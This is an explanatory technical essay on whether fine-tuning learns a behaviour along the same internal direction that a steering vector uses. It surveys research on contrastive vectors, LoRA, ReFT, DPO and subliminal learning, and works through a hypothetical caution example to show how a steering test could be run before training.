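# Does a behaviour that a steering vector can induce get learned through the same direction in fine-tuning?

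## What the forecast claims

Steering and fine-tuning both change how a trained language model behaves. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which permanently changes its weights (the numbers it learned). Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. Both methods can induce many of the same behaviours, which suggests a forecast. If a steering vector can already induce a behaviour in a model, fine-tuning for that behaviour will mostly strengthen the vector's direction in the model's internal state.

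Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector for risk preference in the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and tested it on four choices, such as one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Adding the vector pushed the model towards gambling, and subtracting it pushed it towards caution. Suppose a developer has such a vector and fine-tunes the same model on thousands of cautious decisions. Will the training simply teach the model to subtract that vector?

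In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B so that the model would pick the safe option in invented scenarios, without ever labelling an option as safe. They compared the layer's output with and without the fine-tuning at 40 token positions, half of them in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the differences lay along one line, although the method allowed 64 directions. The vocabulary items closest to that line included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "clarinet". They also trained a vector directly, without changing the model's weights, and it did at least as well as the fine-tuning.

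That only partly supports the forecast. Wang and colleagues extracted the direction from a model they had already fine-tuned, and Zhu and colleagues never fine-tuned theirs. Testing the forecast requires finding the vector first and then fine-tuning the same model.

### Where the vector goes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream and written here as h. Each layer computes something from h and adds the result back to it. The vector has thousands of entries (12,288 in GPT-3).

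Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving h along the direction makes the concept more present in what the model computes next. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, on concepts from sentiment to truthfulness. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on a weak form of the hypothesis, in which the structure is approximately linear and stable enough for interventions to work. They also warn that directions overlap, so moving h along one can affect the concept that corresponds to another. Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known behaviour for which researchers have proposed a single direction.

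To steer, one replaces h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The same αv goes in whatever the prompt says.

Fine-tuning works on the weights instead. A weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx, and full fine-tuning may change every entry of W. The cheaper method that most of the experiments use is LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

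W + BA

The matrix A computes r numbers from the input, and B uses them to scale r directions that are added to the output, with r (the rank) far smaller than the size of W. Since B starts at zero, training begins from the unchanged model. At rank one, LoRA can add only a single direction, which is close to steering except that the amount added depends on the input. Very low ranks often suffice. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, rank one gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%. They did not expect this to hold for every task, and suggested that retraining the whole model should work better for a language absent from pretraining.

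Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, sits between the two. It leaves the weights alone, as steering does, but trains an edit of h that varies with h. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) is

h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R span a small subspace. Rh is the current position of h in that subspace, and the edit replaces it with Mh + b. R, M and b are learned in training. If M equals R, Mh and Rh cancel, leaving h + Rᵀb, so the edit adds the same vector whatever h is. A steering vector is therefore a special case of ReFT. For small changes, adding a vector and updating weights are nearly the same operation, as derived in the next section.

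### Three kinds of vector, and when one can have them

Papers use "steering vector" for objects that become available at very different times, but a forecast can use only those available before the fine-tuning it predicts. The reference point is the starting model, which is the model just before that fine-tuning, whether or not it has already been instruction-tuned.

A contrastive vector comes from the starting model alone. One runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts the averages:

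v = mean of h(x⁺) − mean of h(x⁻)

For example, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's state under an instruction such as "You love cats" with its state under a neutral instruction. This takes no training and few prompts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) used 50 pairs of prompts for each trait.

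To make a trained vector, one chooses an objective, freezes the model's weights and adjusts v by gradient descent until the steered model scores well. This vector also exists before the fine-tuning, but making it requires the training data or something close to it, so it amounts to a trial run of the fine-tuning that trains one vector instead of all the model's weights. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, makes much the same distinction between reading a representation off inputs and optimising one for outputs.

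The fine-tuning shift is the average difference that training made:

s = mean of [h_tuned(x) − h_start(x)], over the same inputs x

The activation shift that fine-tuning causes can be computed only after training is over. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call the input-by-input version of this shift an "oracle" and use it only as a theoretical target. The shift is easy to confuse with a trained vector. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a vector extracted from the activation changes LoRA caused and a vector trained directly each reproduced the fine-tuned behaviour. Only the directly trained vector could have served as a prediction, because extracting the other required the fine-tuned model.

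Contrastive and trained vectors can support a forecast, but the shift can only help to grade it, because the shift can't be measured until after fine-tuning. Adding the shift to the starting model and recovering the behaviour is a good way to explain a finished fine-tune, but not to predict one.

Some vectors fit the scheme loosely. The one that worked for Zhu and colleagues came from the starting model, but they obtained it by regressing the model's choices between gambles on its activations. Their plain contrastive vector, made from lists of words about risk and safety, had little effect on the same choices. A developer who had tried only the word lists might have wrongly concluded that the model had no usable direction for caution.

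### Four claims inside one forecast

Fine-tuning might produce the behaviour by reweighting, which means changing how strongly, or on which inputs, the model uses directions and circuits it already has. It might instead take a new route, which means producing the behaviour through directions or circuits other than those the steering vector used. The forecast is that fine-tuning will reweight the steering vector's direction.

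The LoRA paper gives an early argument for reweighting. Hu and colleagues took a rank-4 update to one of GPT-3's attention matrices and measured how much of the original matrix lay in the subspace that the update used. The original matrix had size 0.32 there, compared with 0.02 in a random subspace, and the update had size 6.91. They concluded that fine-tuning had amplified, about twentyfold, features that the model had learned in pretraining but not emphasised. But the whole original matrix had size 61.95, so very little of it lay in that subspace, and fine-tuning that created a new route might well produce similar figures.

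"Training will turn up the direction that steers" runs together at least four claims, and people who argue about the forecast are often defending different ones. From weakest to strongest:

1. The behaviour claim: fine-tuning will produce the behaviour.
2. The direction claim: the fine-tuning shift will point along the steering vector.
3. The dependence claim: the behaviour of the fine-tuned model will rely on that direction, so that projecting it out (removing the part of h that lies along it) takes the behaviour away.
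4. The completeness claim: nothing else of importance will change, and the fine-tuned model will act like the starting model with the vector added.

The behaviour claim is almost trivial when the training examples display the behaviour. A model trained on cautious choices will choose cautiously, and predicting that doesn't require a vector. The claim is much more likely to fail when the data show no trace of the behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested such a case in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated text. In their study, students picked up a preference for an animal from lists of numbers. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preference more strongly when a contrastive vector for it steered the untrained model well (correlation 0.752).

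The direction claim is usually tested with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The test needs a comparison run because, in the same experiments, students trained on numbers from a teacher with no animal preference still showed a similarity of about 0.1 to the animal vectors.

Even a close match in direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Blank and colleagues tested whether the behaviour depends on the fine-tuning shift by resetting the student's component along that shift to the starting model's value. This removed over half of the acquired preference, which is a lot for one direction out of thousands. The result partly supports the dependence claim but counts against completeness, since a good part of the behaviour survived.

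*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence against completeness. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, and the student was trained only on the teacher's text about other things. The student picked up part of the skill, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.38. A single vector optimised for the task reached 0.39 in the starting model, so the ordinary test set did not distinguish the two. On inputs unlike the training ones, the student scored 0.29 and the vector 0.11. The vector also fell short at counting letters in a phrase. The best vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while the best student reached 59.8%. When the true count lay outside the range used in training, the vector got nothing right and the student got 11.1%.

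### Why steering success shows only that a route exists

The steering test measures, before training, whether and how strongly a vector induces the behaviour in the starting model. A successful test shows that at least one vector induces the behaviour at the layer and strength tested. Training instead adjusts all the trainable weights by following the gradient of a loss, so it may reach a different solution from that vector.

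There are usually many solutions. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a compact argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output is roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each entry of h. If some vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then v and v + u steer identically while pointing in different directions. Their main experiment is weaker than the argument. They added random perpendicular vectors to v and saw almost no change in behaviour, but v itself was still there doing the work. More telling is their comparison of contrastive vectors with vectors from a different method, principal component analysis. The two had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet differed little in their effect on the traits. (Two vectors that both steer feebly would also pass that check.)

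A low cosine similarity between the steering vector and the fine-tuning shift does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning produces the behaviour through a different mechanism, because the mismatch may lie in components that have no effect.

Wang and colleagues studied a case closer to the developer's problem. They taught Gemma that a meaningless codename stood for a numerical function, such as 3x + 2. The obvious contrastive vector, the model's state on the real function minus its state on the codename, works in early layers. The trained vectors also worked, but they had very low similarity to the contrastive vector, and low similarity to one another when only the random seed changed. If two runs on the same objective produce different vectors, a contrastive vector is at best one of several candidates for what a full fine-tune will learn.

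A trained vector can also work even if the concept is new to the model, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already learned the concept. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a trained vector captured part of the function computed by a random network, which could not have appeared in any pretraining text. Before training, the model gave an answer in the right format 3 times in 3,000. A vector's few thousand adjustable numbers can evidently hold some new information.

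The strength at which a vector induces a behaviour also matters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the steering strength α and tracked both the model's preference for the target concept and its ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer. Preference rose with strength and then levelled off, while coherence was best near zero and declined from there. A vector that induces caution only at a strength that garbles the text still passes the test, but fine-tuning penalises garbled text and so is unlikely to produce caution in the same way.

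### What the forecast has to beat

An answer before training is useful because fine-tuning takes more compute than a few hundred runs of the model, and a developer who steers first can see side effects early. If the direction claim holds, a monitor built on the starting model's direction also has a fair chance of working after training. Dubiński and colleagues add a safety reason. Traits can pass between models through data that looks harmless, and inspecting such data will not reveal what the model will learn.

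The forecast is most useful as a baseline, a predictor that needs little compute and that more compute-intensive ones must beat. Dubiński and colleagues needed baselines to interpret their R² of 0.38, which looks low on its own but is higher than the 0 from always guessing the average and the 0.27 from a simple linear formula. The steering forecast can serve the same purpose for predictions about training. If a trial fine-tune on a tenth of the data predicts the outcome no better than a contrastive vector does, the trial was not worth paying for.

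A simpler rule, that a model learns whatever its training examples show, can also predict behaviour. For the developer with the cautious examples, that rule already predicts the behaviour correctly. A forecast from her vector adds something only if it correctly predicts the direction fine-tuning will use, how much the model will depend on that direction, or what else will change.

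## When an added vector and a weight update do the same thing

In one case steering and fine-tuning are exactly the same operation. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where x is the layer's input and the bias b is a fixed list of learned numbers. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

which is what the layer would compute if training had changed its bias by αv. The match involves no approximation and holds however large α is. It also covers a vector added to the residual stream after a layer, since in most transformers the layer's last matrix writes straight into the stream. A developer who fine-tunes only that bias is training a steering vector, whatever she calls it.

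Training usually changes W as well. Xu and colleagues put the different methods into one formula, in which an intervention adds ΔWx + Δb to the layer's output:

- A steering vector adds only Δb.
- LoRA adds only ΔWx, with ΔW = BA.
- Fine-tuning the whole layer adds both.

ΔWx generally differs from token to token, while Δb is the same for every token. Standard LoRA does not change b, so it can closely match the effect of a steering vector only if BAx is nearly the same for every x.

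For some behaviours, adding a constant vector works almost as well as updating the weights. Xu and colleagues trained a vector, a LoRA and the weights themselves, each at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B. On a classification test of psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified model scored 50%, the trained vector reached 97%, and LoRA and direct weight training both reached 100%. A contrastive vector, the kind a developer is most likely to have before training, scored only 53%.

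The curves of preference and coherence against strength had much the same shape for all three. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the curves measure only outputs, and interventions along different directions could produce the same curve.

### A rank-one update in small numbers

The simplest change to W is a rank-one update, written uaᵀ. For an input x it adds

u(a·x)

where a·x is a single number, the sum of the products of matching entries. The vector u sets the direction of the change, and a sets how much of it each token gets.

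Suppose each input has two entries. The first is 5 for every token, and the second is higher when the text is about gambling. Let u be a direction for caution. The table uses invented numbers to show how many copies of u each of three updates would add.

| Token | x | a = (0.2, 0) | a = (0.2, 0.5) | a = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" | (5, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| "the" | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
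| "bet" | (5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With a = (0.2, 0), the update depends only on the entry that never varies, so it adds exactly u every time, just as a steering vector would. With a = (0, 1), the update makes the model more cautious about bets and less cautious about ships, which no constant vector can do. The middle column mixes the two.

Any rank-one update splits in the same way. If x̄ is the average input, then

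u(a·x) = u(a·x̄) + u(a·(x − x̄))

The first part is a steering vector. The second part depends on the input and averages to zero. The smaller the second part is compared with the first, the more a weight update acts like steering.

This matters when checking a forecast, because the fine-tuning shift is an average and keeps only the constant part of the update. For a = (0, 1), the shift is zero even though the update changes the model on exactly the tokens a developer interested in gambling would care about. All three updates also move the output along the same line, so Wang and colleagues' finding that nearly all of a fine-tune's effects lay along one line doesn't by itself show whether the update was constant or conditional. To tell which it was, one has to compare how far the outputs move along that line.

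### Inside a gated layer

A real transformer layer has several matrices with nonlinear steps between them. Adila and colleagues compared steering and fine-tuning for the gated MLP, the part of a Llama, Gemma or Qwen layer that processes each token's vector separately. It computes

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

output = W_d m

W_u turns h into a long list of numbers, and W_g produces a gate for each one. φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies each number by its gate. W_d maps the result, m, back to the size of the residual stream.

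Suppose first that the weights stay fixed and the input changes by a small Δh. A first-order expansion keeps the terms proportional to Δh and drops smaller ones, such as those proportional to its square. The output then changes by roughly

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

The first term in the brackets comes from the gates moving, and the second from the numbers they scale.

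Now suppose that h stays fixed and training changes the three matrices slightly. The output changes by roughly

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ ((ΔW_g)h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ ((ΔW_u)h) ]

The brackets have the same form as before. Steering at the MLP's input reproduces them if W_g Δh = (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh = (ΔW_u)h. This is a strict condition because one Δh has to satisfy both equations. A constant Δh also has to satisfy them for every token, although the right-hand sides change with h. A constant Δh can come close only if the right-hand sides barely vary, which is the same condition as in the rank-one example.

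The leftover term, (ΔW_d)m, comes from a change in how the MLP writes its result and has no counterpart in the steering expansion. Adila and Cooper explain in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post on the same work, that steering before the MLP always produces W_d times something, so no Δh can reach a direction that W_d is unable to write. In a large model, W_d may well be able to write in every direction, but a suitable Δh would still have to exist at each token.

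Steering after the MLP avoids the problem because the edit is added directly to the output. An edit that can vary freely with the input could then reproduce (ΔW_d)m exactly, but a constant vector can match only its average, since m differs from token to token.

There is one more choice of place, before or after the layer adds the MLP's output back to the residual stream. An edit computed from the MLP's output alone has no access to the stream itself. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the whole block's output across the layers of a small Llama model, so they put their edits after the addition. (The percentage compares the sizes of outputs, which is an indirect guide to where fine-tuning makes its changes.)

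Adding a constant vector v to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it at the end of the block, because the MLP's output is simply summed with the residual stream. The argument for steering at the end of the block concerns what an edit can depend on, so it doesn't apply to a constant vector.

The expansion also leaves out weight changes inside attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Attention scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector q from one by a "key" vector k from the other. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, derive what happens when training changes both. Up to a scaling factor, the score changes by

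q·Δk + Δq·k + Δq·Δk

Every term depends on both tokens, so fine-tuning that changes where the model attends will usually shift the same token by different amounts in different contexts.

### Functions that only one method can express

Adila and colleagues also prove that steering and fine-tuning can each do things the other cannot. Their Proposition 4.1 uses a simplified layer that outputs x + WF(x), where F is a fixed set of nonlinear features. Fine-tuning changes W, so it can't rescale x, which bypasses W. Steering in this proposition multiplies the output by a matrix after the addition, so it can't treat x and F(x) separately when they lie in the same subspace.

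Their example puts both x and F(x) on the horizontal axis of a plane. F is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The unmodified layer outputs (x + F(x), 0). Fine-tuning can turn this into

(x + pF(x), qF(x))

and steering can turn it into

(k(x + F(x)), l(x + F(x)))

for any numbers p, q, k and l. Take x = 1 and x = −1, for which the layer's first output is 2 and −1. To raise the 2 to 3 and leave the −1 alone, fine-tuning sets p = 2. Steering fails, because it would need k = 1.5 for one input and k = 1 for the other. To halve both outputs, steering sets k = 0.5. Fine-tuning fails this time, because F(−1) is zero and the −1 stays put whatever p is. Training both together allows x and F(x) to have separate weights.

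A steering vector belongs to neither family. Adding 0.5 to the first output gives 2.5 and −0.5, which neither method in the proposition can produce alone, and adding a constant cannot produce the two changes above. The proposition is about edits that scale with the activation, so it does not directly compare fine-tuning with the vectors used in the steering test. It also holds F fixed, but fine-tuning the weights inside F can change the features themselves, as Adila and colleagues note.

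The same caution applies to their main result. They trained rank-8 edits at the end of every block in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six benchmarks of commonsense, mathematics and list operations. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% of the parameters. But each edit had the form W₂W₁h, where h is the current activation, so it was closer to a small weight update than to a constant steering vector. The result is strong evidence that small edits to activations can replace fine-tuning on these tasks, but it provides no evidence about whether constant vectors can do the same.

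A version with a single trained vector per layer fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, and the gap depended heavily on the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors matched full fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (91.7% against 91.6%), but trailed it by 4.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Qwen 3 4B, they trailed by 11.8 points on ListOps, where the model has to evaluate nested operations on lists. This may be partly because the added vector is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry any information about the particular list.

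### Why preference training might favour one direction

The mathematics so far covers what each method can express. Raina and colleagues (2025) made an argument, which Jafari and colleagues restate, about what training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) will do. DPO trains a model on pairs of completions and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

At the end of the network, the model scores each possible next token y by multiplying the final hidden state h by a fixed vector for that token, e(y). To get a probability, it exponentiates the score and divides by a total over all tokens. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

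log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = h·(e(y⁺) − e(y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the preferred token and y⁻ the other one. The gradient of this gap with respect to h is e(y⁺) − e(y⁻), whatever the prompt. DPO's loss multiplies that gradient by a number that depends on the example, which changes its length but not the line it lies on. If training moves h only a little, so that a linear approximation holds, the final state ends up near

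h₀ + αd

where h₀ is the starting model's state and d is roughly the same for every example. On this account DPO learns a steering vector.

The derivation is exact for one pair of tokens, but real training data contain many pairs. Suppose each of the developer's examples offers a safe and a risky option, and the safe one is labelled A in half of them and B in the rest. Half the gradients then point along e(A) − e(B) and half point the opposite way. A constant added to the final state would only make the model favour one letter. To learn caution, the model has to change something earlier, where it represents which option is safe before it picks a letter. A single direction may still produce that change, but this derivation doesn't establish it.

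Longer completions cause a similar problem. Jafari and colleagues point out that the formula is exact only at the position where the two completions first differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, and the gap between their probabilities is no longer one hidden state multiplied by one vector.

The local approximation also ignores how a gradient on h becomes a change in h. Training changes the weights, which changes h. To first order, each gradient is multiplied by a matrix that depends on the network and the inputs. Unless that matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, it changes the gradient's direction.

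Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train low-rank updates to attention matrices, then measured the cosine similarity between the average shift for each concept and a contrastive vector for that concept. The similarity varied across concepts. They add that a low similarity would be evidence only against the shift following that contrastive vector, since it might still follow another fixed direction.

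### Turning a finished fine-tune into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, worked in the other direction. They took trained LoRA updates and computed the steering vector that comes closest to each. Multiply the update by a number s, so that s = 0 is the starting model and s = 1 is the fine-tuned one. For small s, the activation at a given layer is approximately

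h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s h′(x)

where h′(x) is the direction and speed at which the activation begins to move as s rises from zero. It depends on the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts. That average is the constant vector with the smallest squared error.

The error has two sources. The first is curvature, since the activation may not move in a straight line as s grows. This error is at most proportional to s² times the largest second derivative along the path. The second is variation in h′(x) between inputs. The layer in the invented table above is linear, so all the error there comes from this variation.

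Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They used trained classifiers to measure how often the outputs showed the requested styles, alone and in combination. Vectors computed from the LoRA updates and added at one layer averaged 46.4%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary contrastive vectors. But these better vectors can't be used to predict what fine-tuning will do, because they can only be computed after it.

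The weight updates did much better than vectors computed from them and added at every layer, as the table shows. In both cases the researchers combined the updates using a procedure that also tries to reduce curvature.

| Model | All styles: vectors | All styles: weight updates | Analogies: vectors | Analogies: weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.2% | 92.4% | 66.0% | 86.8% |
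| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 78.9% | 0.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 34.3% | 68.5% | 0.3% | 61.5% |

The constant vectors kept most of the effect on Qwen but lost about half of it on Mistral and Gemma, where the analogies disappeared. Using more layers did not reliably help, since vectors at a single layer had produced analogies 16.6% of the time on Mistral.

This result counts against the completeness claim, that a fine-tuned model will act like the starting model with a vector added, because even a vector derived from the fine-tune can fail to reproduce the fine-tune's behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the direction claim. A vector trained directly on the analogies might have worked where this linear estimate did not, and the weight updates on Mistral and Gemma may have used the same direction in amounts that depended on the prompt.

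### Why equal expressive power does not settle the forecast

The mathematics shows only that, for small changes, a weight update can have the same effect as an added vector if the update does nearly the same thing to every input. Whether training produces such an update depends on the data and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

The training data can determine whether a weight update acts like an added vector, as the invented tokens show. When plain gradient descent takes one step on a linear layer, the change in W is a sum over training tokens of each token's desired output change times its input. Suppose training pushes the output towards caution, along u, at "bet" and has no effect elsewhere. The update is then proportional to uaᵀ, where a = (5, 1) is the input for "bet". Its strength a·x is 26 for "bet", 25 for "the" and 24 for "ship". Training on gambling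 alone therefore produces nearly the same effect as a steering vector, because all three inputs share a large first entry.

If the data also includes examples that call for equally strong movement away from caution at "ship", the two contributions give a = (5, 1) − (5, −1) = (0, 2). The strengths become 2, 0 and −2, and the update is entirely conditional. The same vector u would have passed the steering test in both cases. This suggests that a developer should look for contrasting examples in her data before forecasting a constant shift, although later training steps and other optimisers can change the result.

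The location of the trainable numbers also affects training, even when they amount to a single constant vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector in the residual stream with a bias inside the block, as trained by BitFit, which fine-tunes only biases. The steering vector's gradient is α times g, the gradient that reaches the stream. The bias's gradient is g multiplied by a matrix, because g first passes back through the rest of the block. Unless that matrix is a multiple of the identity, the two gradients point in different directions and training explores different solutions. A bias added directly to the stream, the exact case with which the comparison began, is an exception because g reaches it unchanged.

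Adila and colleagues provide some support for the forecast. Their Proposition 4.2 concerns a weight update and an activation edit trained together to reduce a squared error. Early in training, both fit the same remaining errors, and if the leading directions of their gradients coincide, both learn the same subspace. In a Llama model trained on Winogrande, a commonsense test, those directions largely coincided at the three layers they examined. After ordinary joint training, the shifts produced by the update and the edit were also highly correlated across 100 prompts. But the activation edit was trained on the same examples as the weights. A contrastive vector comes from separate prompts, and the proposition doesn't link it to the errors that fine-tuning will correct.

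They then forced the activation edit to stay perpendicular to the directions that the weight update could write to. This mostly preserved accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 22.8% to 24.4% on GSM8K and slipped from 51.3% to 50.9% on Winogrande. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the gain may not be real. The perpendicular edits stayed large and did no obvious harm, which suggests that the directions training uses by default are not the only ones that would work.

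## Running the steering test before training

The mathematics doesn't determine the forecast, so the developer has to run the steering test on her starting model. Her choices at each step can change whether the same model passes or fails.

### From a behaviour to a vector

The developer begins by deciding what counts as caution and how to score it. She could use a set of fixed choices, as Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did when testing contrastive vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. One of Braun's questions offers $10 now or $100 after a week, to measure a preference for immediate rewards. The score for each question is

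m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer. A logit is the model's score for a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The steering effect is m with the vector minus m without it. This measure picks up even weak pushes, so a vector can have a clear effect on m while the model goes on making the same choices.

She could also let the model write freely and have a judge score the text, which is slower but closer to how people will use the fine-tuned model. Wehner and colleagues report preliminary evidence that vectors made from short answers don't steer long ones well, so passing a multiple-choice test is weak evidence about a model that will write paragraphs of financial advice.

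Next she builds contrast pairs. Braun made two copies of each question, added the matching answer to one and the opposite answer to the other, and recorded the model's state at the answer token. If the safe option is always A, the vector will contain the difference between A and B as well as the difference between caution and risk. Making A and B the safe option equally often removes the letter difference on average. Even with balanced data, Tan and colleagues (2024), whose work Braun built on, found that a model's bias towards particular answer tokens explained some of the failures.

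About 100 pairs are usually enough to compute a steering vector. For most behaviours, Braun's vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with vectors from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs it was above 0.95. Braun also compared seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and added answers. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A developer can therefore be more confident that she can find a vector that works than that fine-tuning will use the same direction.

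She then computes the difference of means at each layer, which takes little compute because two runs per pair supply the activations for every layer. Other ways to get a direction from the same data include training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and using its weights. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 11 tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means averaged 75.9%, logistic regression 74.3% and a nonlinear classifier 73.8%. The choice mattered more in a 1-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression led by 55.1% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues' contrastive vector from word lists failed where their regression worked, so it is worth trying at least two methods before recording a failure.

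### Choosing the layer, strength and tokens

The developer needs separate prompts for computing the vector, choosing its layer and strength, and reporting the result. With 32 layers and ten strengths, she has 320 combinations, and the best one will look good partly by luck on the prompts she used to choose it.

Steering usually works best at middle layers, and Braun used layer 13 of 32. A vector at the last layer may do little more than swap one output token for another. Hsu and colleagues added a vector after every layer, which gives steering more chances to work but makes the forecast less specific about where fine-tuning will act.

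Finding the steering strength takes the most time, because each candidate strength requires new text. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the search took about an hour per task on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Steering every token is the default but not always the best choice. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to bring ten concepts into Gemma-2-9B's answers. Their concept score and overall score both run from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

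| Tokens steered | Best concept score | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, prompt and answer | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Every prompt token | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 1.14 | 0.92 |

Steering four tokens was enough. The difference was larger on a short version of GSM8K. The unmodified model scored 93.0%. When Bao and colleagues steered it with vectors they had trained for other concepts, accuracy fell to 8.6% if they steered every token and to 68.4% if they steered only a few prompt tokens.

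The two settings also correspond to different predictions about what fine-tuning will change. Steering every token mimics a change to a bias, which acts on every token. Steering a few prompt tokens changes what later tokens can retrieve through attention, so it is closer to the idea that the model's behaviour is set while it processes the prompt. Bao and colleagues found that the best directions differ between the two settings, so a developer can't simply take a contrastive vector from one and use it in the other.

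### Measuring the dose, the damage and the random control

With the settings fixed, the developer plots the behaviour against the steering strength, including zero and negative values. Braun used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average score. If the average rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 3/3 = 1. The curve near zero matters most for the forecast, because added vectors match weight updates best when the changes are small. A curve that stays flat until some high strength and then jumps suggests that the vector is overwhelming the model.

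A vector can work on average and still fail on many prompts, so Braun also counted the prompts on which it pushed the model the wrong way. A developer should report the share of such prompts along with the slope.

She should score coherence and unrelated abilities at the same strengths, since Xu and colleagues found that coherence declines as steering gets stronger. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied one cause in a form of steering that adds a vector r to attention's queries. Attention depends only on the differences between tokens' scores. Adding λr to a query changes the difference between tokens i and j by

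λ r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d

where the k's are the tokens' keys and d is the length of each key. Unless r is perpendicular to the difference between the keys, steering moves attention from one token to the other.

In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from those tokens, more so as λ grew. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of r that affected attention most, they protected performance on reasoning tests but largely eliminated the steering, even when the removed directions accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys. For this kind of steering, the useful effect and the damage therefore come partly from the same parts of r. A vector added to the residual stream changes the values and the MLP's input as well as the keys, so attention can explain only part of the damage there.

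Steering can also have different side effects from fine-tuning for the same behaviour. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B towards step-by-step mathematics, accuracy on their questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 46 points. A LoRA trained for the same task lowered it by only 10 points. A developer who used the steered model to predict side effects would have greatly overestimated the drop from fine-tuning.

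The matched random control repeats the test with random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and tokens. Each random vector needs its own search for the best strength, or the comparison will favour the real vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hsu and colleagues' random vectors averaged 24.7% across the 11 tasks, compared with 73.8% for extracted ones. The unmodified model averaged 19%, based on their figures for each task, so almost all of the effect depended on the direction.

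### Writing the forecast down

Before training, the developer should save the vector and write down the settings, the curve, the side effects, the random results and what she expects fine-tuning to do. Otherwise she can search through 32 layers and several vectors afterwards and report whichever matches best.

An entry for the caution vector might look like this, with invented numbers:

- Vector: difference of means from 200 pairs, layer 18, added at every token.
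- Result: safe choices rise from 45% to 80%, and GSM8K accuracy falls by 2 points. The best of 20 random vectors reaches 50%.
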